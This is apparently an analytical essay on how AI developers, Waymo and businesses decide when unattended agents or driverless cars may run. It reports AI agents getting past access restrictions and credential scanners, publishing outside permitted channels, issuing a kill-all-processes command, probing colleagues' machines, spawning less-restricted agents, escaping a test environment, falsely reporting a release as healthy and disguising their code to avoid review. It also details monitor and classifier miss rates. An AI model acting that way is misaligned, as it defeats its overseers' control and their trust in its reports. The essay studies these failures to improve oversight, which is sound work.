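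Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which called for a public submission. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published the result.

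OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The leaked idea was harmless, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn a dangerous one either.

In a second case, the model learned that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable by itself. A check that approves one action at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

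OpenAI paused access and changed several things:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, after finding that its models tended to forget them.
- It built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue the work after a false alarm.
- It gave users a better view of long sessions and more control over them.

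Before restoring access, OpenAI ran a replay test, putting the model back into a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

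One of those misses is hard to consider minor. When its commands stopped responding, the model issued an instruction that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the instruction timed out. In another case, the model explored several of its user's live machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. In a third, it started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job required.

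OpenAI does not explain its low rating for the first case, which is defensible if the machine held only disposable work. If OpenAI rated the case low only because nothing happened, it used the wrong standard for an unattended agent. An operator should grade a near miss by the harm it would have done, because a similar instruction may not time out next time.

Replaying old incidents also mainly tests for repeats of those incidents. OpenAI does not report the number of environments or the share of actions caught, and it notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The test is evidence that the monitor had improved, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour, so keeping access limited after the restart was sensible.

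### First use and restart compared

Anthropic reported that it paused its internal cyber evaluations after its models reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. The company resumed most of the training with a new automated check, adapted so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them, and others until an updated check was ready. Anthropic also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

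| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Tests during training, then the 24-hour review and approval by research leaders | Existing evaluations |
| Extent of first use | Widespread internal use after 24 hours | Limited internal use under monitoring |
| What it later paused | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | All internal use of the long-running model |
| Before restart | New automated checks; review by people for some environments | New evaluations, further training, a trajectory monitor, more user control and a replay test |
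| Operational matters considered | General readiness; false claims of finished work | Memory for instructions; needless interruptions by safeguards |
| Safety matters considered | Hidden goals, theft of weights or keys, evasion of safeguards | Getting past restrictions; severity of what the monitor missed |

Both companies asked for more specific evidence at the restart than at first use, because by then they knew what to look for. Before first use, an operator doesn't know this, so limiting access is the better protection. For that reason, OpenAI's narrow start was wiser than Anthropic's move from a small testing group to widespread use, although it did not prevent a public leak. At its restart, Anthropic cleared environments one at a time, which let it resume most of its work without clearing the hardest cases before they were ready.

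Neither company describes a required completion rate. Employees will stop using an agent that wastes their time, but they may not notice one that wrongly reports success. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude reported a production release as healthy without checking enough. In another, Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. The first case is an operational failure that becomes dangerous if nobody checks the release again. The second weakens the review requirement, which is meant to ensure that someone checks the agent's work.

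In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot assessment of whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running copies of themselves or other agents without their developer's control. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the pilot, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so on a minimal scale. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour, but only in artificial scenarios. Google DeepMind's safety framework also provides for external evaluations "as appropriate". Such a commitment gives outsiders a role in assessing a model's risks but does not state what an internal agent must show before activation.

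### How much of the agents' work people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles the companies' own figures on their internal agents. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research, including its review and decisions, to agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

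People read very little of this activity for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two per thousand, and people read about 50 of them. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 internal coding trajectories went to further review. The two companies count different things, so the figures don't show that either one is more careful.

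They also leave out some human attention, since an engineer who starts an agent may read its work whether or not a monitor has flagged it. If almost all transcripts are harmless, reading more of them at random would achieve little. The important number is the chance that a serious case is among the 50.

Anthropic's August risk report gives reasons to doubt that monitoring will catch problems. According to thezvi, a second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. One monitor covers only a quarter of the potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools, although another covers most of the same traffic in less depth. The report also describes an instance where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

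An operator that relies on such a system should test the whole chain before activation, because the second stage may discard cases that the first stage caught. The operator can plant transcripts of known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many reach a person.

AI developers are under pressure to reduce human review. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents speed up other work, each remaining human step holds up more of it, and a company that keeps the step falls further behind one that removes it.

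### Who gives the go-ahead

Pistillo and colleagues found that senior staff and committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Depending on the company and the decision, they include chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and the officers responsible for scaling policies.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI agents may soon approve expensive training runs, new deployments or weaker oversight of other agents. They cite company forecasts that AI systems will develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

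The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the earlier ones. In the main example, agents designed every experiment in a project at Anthropic while a person set the direction. This shows agents taking over research tasks, and perhaps some choices about research, but it does not show an agent authorising anything.

However, humans can lose real control over the decision even if they formally keep it. Agents already produce test data and environments, and they also summarise, filter and analyse the results. A committee that reads only their summary still makes the decision, but it relies on the honesty and competence of the kind of system it is judging. This could start what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned agent distorts the tests or training of the next model and leaves the developer unaware of the fault.

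Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, developers should apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. A modest version would be useful now, in which the people who approve an internal agent see some raw results that no model has selected or summarised, and a different team repeats the most important test.

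### The dispute over Anthropic's deadline

Outsiders learn about these decisions mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic has set itself rules about this, and some readers think it broke one of them with Mythos Preview.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff received access to the model. It required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk assessment when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published the discussion, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

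The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* makes two arguments, the stronger being that several partner companies had already used Mythos for weeks before 7 April. If access for selected partners counts as public deployment, the discussion was late. One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, who had none. Another pointed out that Anthropic's system card cites the rule on public deployment when explaining why the company published the discussion.

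The post's second argument concerns the 30 days, and its writer considers that case unclear. It depends on what "significant" means and when Anthropic determined that the model qualified. *joanv's shortform* raises the related question of whether Mythos Preview belonged in the general risk report that Anthropic had published on 24 February. The replies under the post are from other readers, not Anthropic.

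The critics have the better case on the first argument, because Anthropic's own explanation treats a release to selected organisations as triggering the rule. The second argument concerns a more serious flaw. The period started when the company reached a conclusion about whether a model qualified, but the policy set no deadline for reaching one. A company could therefore put off the decision and use the model internally for months without breaking the rule.

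A better rule would be triggered by an event. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that whenever developers deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report and argue why the model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's 24-hour review would be a natural time to decide whether a model needs a report, since the company already has to judge the model's risks then.

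### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a report submitted on time contains only what the developer has found and chosen to disclose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. So far, most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. They could see how a model answered, but not what permissions it had inside the company or who read the alarms.

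METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

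Charnock and colleagues want a permanent arrangement that covers at least the monitoring of internal agents, limits on what they can access, and the models' alignment. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government.

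Companies have reasons to hesitate, since on-site evaluators would see trade secrets, might uncover legally awkward facts, and would take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues argue that vetting, supervision and agreed rules on publication can manage these problems, as in banking and nuclear power, where inspectors already work on site. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later made a similar commitment. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

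Permanent evaluators would address one weakness of Anthropic's first review, because they could follow an agent through months of long sessions. They would have less influence over the decision to activate an agent for the first time, which a company may make in a day, while the public report might not appear for three months. Under the proposal, evaluators can criticise a decision and take it to the board, but they can't keep an agent switched off.

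That would change if the evaluators could delay activation until they had seen the evidence for the firm safety limits. Companies would find this power much harder to accept than a quarterly report. The evaluators would also need far more staff, since one employee carried out the first assessment, at Anthropic, and the second, at OpenAI, lasted less than a week.

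## What must a driverless car operator show before removing the driver?

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metro areas. Before its cars use a major new release with nobody at the wheel, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable by comparing the release with targets on twelve criteria. On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company has had more trouble on freeways, and in 2026 it twice halted driverless freeway rides in California after cars drove into closed lanes.

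*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, gives the most detailed public account of a release gate for an unattended system. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the gate applies to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle models. Waymo's cars run unattended even though they can request advice from a remote employee in unusual situations, because the software decides when to request it and does the driving.

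### What "absence of unreasonable risk" means

Industry standards and US law both define vehicle safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, one of those standards, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. This definition allows some crashes, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. Waymo sets targets, then uses simulation, closed-course tests and public-road driving to predict whether a release will meet them. After launch, it checks the predictions against what the cars do.

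Favarò and colleagues want evidence of both a fleet's overall record, such as crashes per million miles, and its conduct in single situations, such as stopping for a school bus. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still drive past stopped school buses, because most of the time no child steps out. It can also behave perfectly in every test and still crash often on the road if the tests left out the situations that cause crashes.

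Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses these layers to structure the company's safety case, the written argument that its approval method works. The architectural layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and the behavioural layer covers how the car drives. The operational layer includes helping riders, retrieving cars and maintaining them.

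### The twelve criteria

Some criteria measure how well the car performs. Others measure whether staff have completed a piece of safety work, and how rigorously.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Analysts have worked out how parts could fail or people could misuse them, and engineers have reduced each risk above a set level | Process |
| Cybersecurity | Staff have rated vulnerabilities by ease of attack and possible harm, and dealt with the serious ones | Process |
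| Verification and validation | Each written requirement has a measurable check, and staff assess the risk of any check not passed | Process |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver | Performance |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Performance |
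| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Performance |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules | Performance |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Performance |
| High-severity assessment | Whether tests cover the situations most likely to injure someone badly, and how the car does in them | Both |
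| Conservative severity estimates | Staff have investigated and settled every bug in scope, assuming the worst plausible harm | Process |
| Risk management | Staff have reviewed every risk still above "very low" and are resolving each one on time | Process |
| Field safety | Staff watch for new dangers in service and can suspend some or all of it | Process |

Favarò and colleagues name system safety, verification, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. Cybersecurity and the bug criterion are also process criteria, since both depend mainly on staff having dealt with every known problem.

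Both types can mislead. A team can finish every planned analysis without thinking of an important hazard, and a car can do well in scenarios that omit it. Waymo's field monitoring is meant to catch hazards that both have missed, but only after the car is on the road.

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates conflicts such as another driver running a red light. It compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger, a harder standard than the average driver. Each scenario counts for or against the car, which must reach a minimum score in each group of similar scenarios. Strong results can therefore make up for weak ones within a group, but a poor score in one group should still be visible to reviewers. In an earlier exercise, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver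 who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo predicts collision risk from actual crashes and the simulated outcomes of near misses. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the comparison with human drivers, whether the new release is worse than earlier ones, and how large the planned deployment is.

### When a stopped car is a danger

Waymo counts a taxi that stops halfway through a trip as a safety problem as well as a failed job, under the criterion it calls impeded progress. A stop is a temporary halt from which the car recovers. A stranding is one from which somebody has to retrieve it. Waymo sets target rates for both, and for improper slowing, in four respects:

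- stops near roads where traffic moves fast
- delays to other vehicles
- trips the car cannot finish, or cars that staff must recover away from a depot
- the estimated contribution to collisions, which has a set bound.

The criterion takes into account where a car stopped, for how long and who was behind it, so it can distinguish a car that stops in a freeway lane from one that stops in a car park. The targets also depend on fleet size, because a delay that would be a nuisance with one car can add to congestion when many cars are waiting at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out and many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at about the same time. The requests piled up, and the slow replies made existing congestion worse.

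The criterion is useful partly because crash statistics miss some of the harm. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits its stopped car. But its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. The comparison does not include a collision between two drivers swerving round a stranded Waymo, or a delay to an ambulance.

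Stopping may be a remaining weakness. About half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 180, were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about one in six for human drivers. Waymo still had 48% fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but it had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The figures don't show which vehicle hit the other or whether an unexpected stop was to blame.

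Waymo reviews operational readiness and incident management readiness in parallel with the twelve criteria. These reviews check whether the company can support what the new software allows. If a release adds freeways, for example, staff must be able to reach a stranded car there quickly and deal with the police. Favarò and colleagues don't specify whether failing one of these reviews automatically stops a release. A failure should stop it, because the risk from a stranded car depends on how long the car stays there.

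### Were Cruise's blocked streets a warning?

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, is the best-known case of operational trouble followed by a severe injury. In 2023, its cars repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic and got in the way of buses and fire crews. That year the state's utilities commission was considering whether to let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services. In comments on the Waymo application, published by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, San Francisco reported new hazards from driverless cars and a significant rise in public complaints. It objected that the draft decisions approved both companies' plans without changes or limits. The Waymo draft relied on a passenger safety plan that the commission found complete and reasonable. Having such a plan is a process criterion, and it gives little information about the cars' effects on other road users.

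The commission approved both companies in August. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

The streets blocked by stalled cars were a warning that Cruise's cars handled unexpected events badly and that the company could not always sort out the results quickly. That was a good reason to delay the expansion. They were a much weaker warning of this injury, which came from almost the opposite fault, a car moving when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is the usual way to keep a disabled car from blocking traffic. An operator that makes its cars quicker to pull over could therefore reduce delays but cause more injuries, unless it tests the manoeuvre with somebody lying near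 the car.

### Who approves a release, and what they approve

At Waymo, each method has an owner, a specialist who runs it, proposes targets and reports on how the new release did. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision on the targets and the release.

Waymo fixes or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation. A separate team of safety specialists writes the safety case and tests the reasoning behind the method, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias. These are sensible protections against a team approving its own product, but everyone involved works for Waymo, which gains from putting the release on the road.

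An approval also determines how Waymo will deploy the release. The board has four main ways to limit the risk:

**Conditions.** It can leave out situations in which the car is less proven, such as dense fog.

**Pace.** It can send the release to part of the fleet first and watch whether the cars perform as predicted.

**Mileage.** It can cap how far the whole fleet drives.

**Places.** It can allow more miles in some cities than in others, for instance because one has heavier or less predictable rain.

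A mileage cap can greatly reduce the harm from an undiscovered fault. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash in 5 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could expect the first crash in about nine days. At 200,000 miles a week, the expected wait would be 25 weeks, giving staff more time to notice near misses and fix the fault. The danger per mile is the same, though, so the cap doesn't make any particular car safer for the people near it. A cap therefore suits a release whose safety is uncertain, but is a poor response to a known serious danger.

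### No automatic veto, and no published numbers

Waymo uses judgement to combine the results for its criteria. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that the criteria have no formal order of priority. They also note that single events have blocked an entire deployment and led to restrictions on a service already running. New criteria start as information for the reviewers and may become formal later.

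Formally, then, good results on some measures can offset poor results on others, though there is also an informal power to block a release. One practical reason for this approach is that the twelve results come in different units, and Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine them into one reliable number for a system this complex. Another is that a rule blocking a release for any missed target could also keep out a better version because of a minor shortfall. A written list of events that always block a release would ensure that a serious danger could not be offset by good results elsewhere, and would leave the rest to judgement.

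The paper contains no numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Some of Waymo's other papers explain how the company sets particular benchmarks. The lack of agreement is a fair reason not to propose an industry standard yet, but a weaker reason to withhold Waymo's own targets, which the company could publish along with its definitions.

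Without the numbers, outsiders can see what Waymo considers but can't check its decisions. They can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely, whether the company has relaxed a target over the years, or whether another operator's "pass" means the same thing. Failures are also hard to diagnose. If cars keep entering closed lanes, the target may have been too lenient, the prediction may have been wrong, or the board may have accepted a known shortfall, and each would need a different remedy.

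### How Aurora and Tesla removed people

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, tracked its progress towards launch with the Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of the safety case for its first route that was complete. This is a process measure, and it can mislead below 100% because the last 1% may be the most important part. At 100% it works like a conjunctive gate, because every claim in the safety case must have its evidence.

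Aurora completed the safety case and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, because they contained some prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the trucks could drive safely without the observer, whose job was not to drive, so the observer's return was not evidence that the software had failed. It did show that an operator can meet its own criteria for removing the driver without having settled whether its main supplier agrees. An operator that depends on another company's vehicle or AI model should get that agreement before activation.

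Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November, Tesla's service still had staff aboard, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some Austin rides without a monitor, starting with a few cars among a larger supervised fleet, which was a sound way to limit risk. But Tesla announced the change without publishing acceptance criteria like Waymo's, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether it was ready to remove the monitors.

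### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
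| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. It does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The least certain step is an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. Without it, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller.

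An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo did better than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles but worse in Austin. The study's data end in 2024, and Waymo's longer record now shows 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

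This is strong evidence that Waymo was right to remove the driver on city streets, but weaker evidence about its process for approving releases. Waymo approves releases one at a time, while the record combines them all, so one poor release could go unnoticed in the average. Waymo also doesn't publish which releases it rejected. The comparison leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles there.

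### What happened on freeways

The problems first appeared in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, about five months after the public launch, when a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more cases followed there on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had improved the response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

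The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote staff better able to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

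The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A day later, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite the earlier restriction and repairs (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026).

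Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, and the cars are staying off freeways in the meantime. The second concerned police directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions and was then in a collision after something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished an update for this problem by 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

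Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo reported no collisions, so crash rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Applying the rules-of-the-road and high-severity criteria should have revealed it, because a car travelling at speed among road workers could easily kill someone. These criteria already existed, and the first recall had described the hazard in detail, but the cars still went back. Waymo hasn't published its target for closed lanes or its freeway mileage, so outsiders can't tell which part of the decision went wrong.

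When Waymo restarted service, it had a chance to apply its own limits on conditions, places and mileage. For example, it could have kept cars off any freeway with scheduled roadworks until a long supervised trial produced no incursions. The recall report mentions better handling of planned closures but no mileage cap or trial of that kind.

A similar problem may have occurred with school buses. In September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Field monitoring detected the case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and Waymo recalled the software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. An investigation does not establish fault, but together with the freeway incidents, it suggests that Waymo's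 tests of repairs deserve more suspicion than its tests of ordinary city driving.

Field monitoring has also worked quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, and the company restricted its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. After the first Phoenix closure incident, nine days earlier, Waymo imposed no such restriction before five more cars made the same mistake. Waymo allows a single event to stop a deployment, but someone must recognise that the event is serious enough. The company should list such events beforehand, including entering an active construction zone at speed. The first such entry should trigger an automatic restriction, and the cars should not return to freeways until the repaired software has passed tests on closures it has not encountered before.

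## How do businesses gate unattended coding and office agents?

Businesses that describe their methods mostly let agents run unattended where they can't reach anything valuable, and have a person approve the results before anyone relies on them. Suppliers similarly advise keeping a person in charge of production systems (the live ones that customers use) and letting agents act alone elsewhere. In two of the best-known failures, an agent working outside production could still reach it.

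### Microsoft's two run modes

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent maintains cloud services, for example by restarting one that has run short of memory. It has two run modes. In Review mode, the agent investigates a problem, proposes a fix and waits for a person to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it applies the fix immediately and then reports what it did.

The operator picks a mode for each incident plan and each scheduled task. Incident plans default to Review. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents in test environments and routine jobs such as daily health checks. A global setting, which also defaults to Review, caps the autonomy of every plan and task. Microsoft writes that most teams leave the cap at Review and switch a few trusted plans or tasks to Autonomous, but according to its own table, none can run in Autonomous under a Review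 cap. An operator should check which setting takes effect before relying on either.

An agent needs both approval and access, which are separate conditions. If an agent in Autonomous mode lacks permission for a resource, it asks a user for temporary access, so at night it would probably have to wait. Permissions therefore still limit what the agent can access if an operator picks the wrong mode.

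Microsoft advises watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then letting triggers run without review if people consistently approve their proposals. Consistent approval is weak evidence by itself. A trigger that fires five times a week produces 20 proposals in four weeks, and even if all 20 are good, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. People also approve requests out of habit, so the operator should count the fixes that worked rather than the approvals.

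Whether an agent works in a production or test system is a rough guide to its risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes, mainly by how reversible they are. On that measure alone, an agent that only reads data, even unattended, is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The two approaches work well together, because irreversible actions are safe in a test environment only if nothing in it can reach production.

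In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent trying to restore a service can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it. Each restart might look reasonable on its own, so the gate should also limit how many repairs the agent may attempt before it has to stop.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Microsoft's agent either asks a person or acts without asking. Claude Code's auto mode takes a middle course by having a model, called the classifier, check actions automatically. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading and searching files need no check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

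The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage errs towards blocking actions, and a slower second stage rechecks those the first one flagged.

The second stage makes the agent more useful but lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The two stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the real cases. Anthropic had just 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

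These rates matter more when nobody is there, because Claude Code ends a non-interactive run after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, instead of turning to a person. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Anthropic's choice to use both stages therefore makes long runs possible but leads to more misses.

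In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later reported that auto mode did better than manual approval in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. The more convincing argument for auto mode is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and any check is an improvement for those users.

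Anthropic warns that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An operator who follows that advice can't use auto mode as the only safeguard for an unattended agent with production access.

### When nobody has stated the limits

An independent test produced much worse figures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They recorded every action each agent proposed and whether the product's own checker allowed it. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. The study found no statistically significant evidence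 that the checkers distinguished between the two.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Unwanted actions it let through | Harmless actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their users' wishes (Anthropic, March 2026) | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside (Anthropic, March 2026) | 5.7% | Not part of the test |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic, August 2026) | 7% | Not part of the test |
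| Plainly dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers (Anthropic, August 2026) | 11% | Not part of the test |
| 24 actions on targets outside the permitted set (Yang and colleagues, November 2026) | 54% | 37% |

The last row differs so much because the classifier didn't have the rules. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approved. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information might well have approved them too.

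Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, owner and component, and showed the checkers the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

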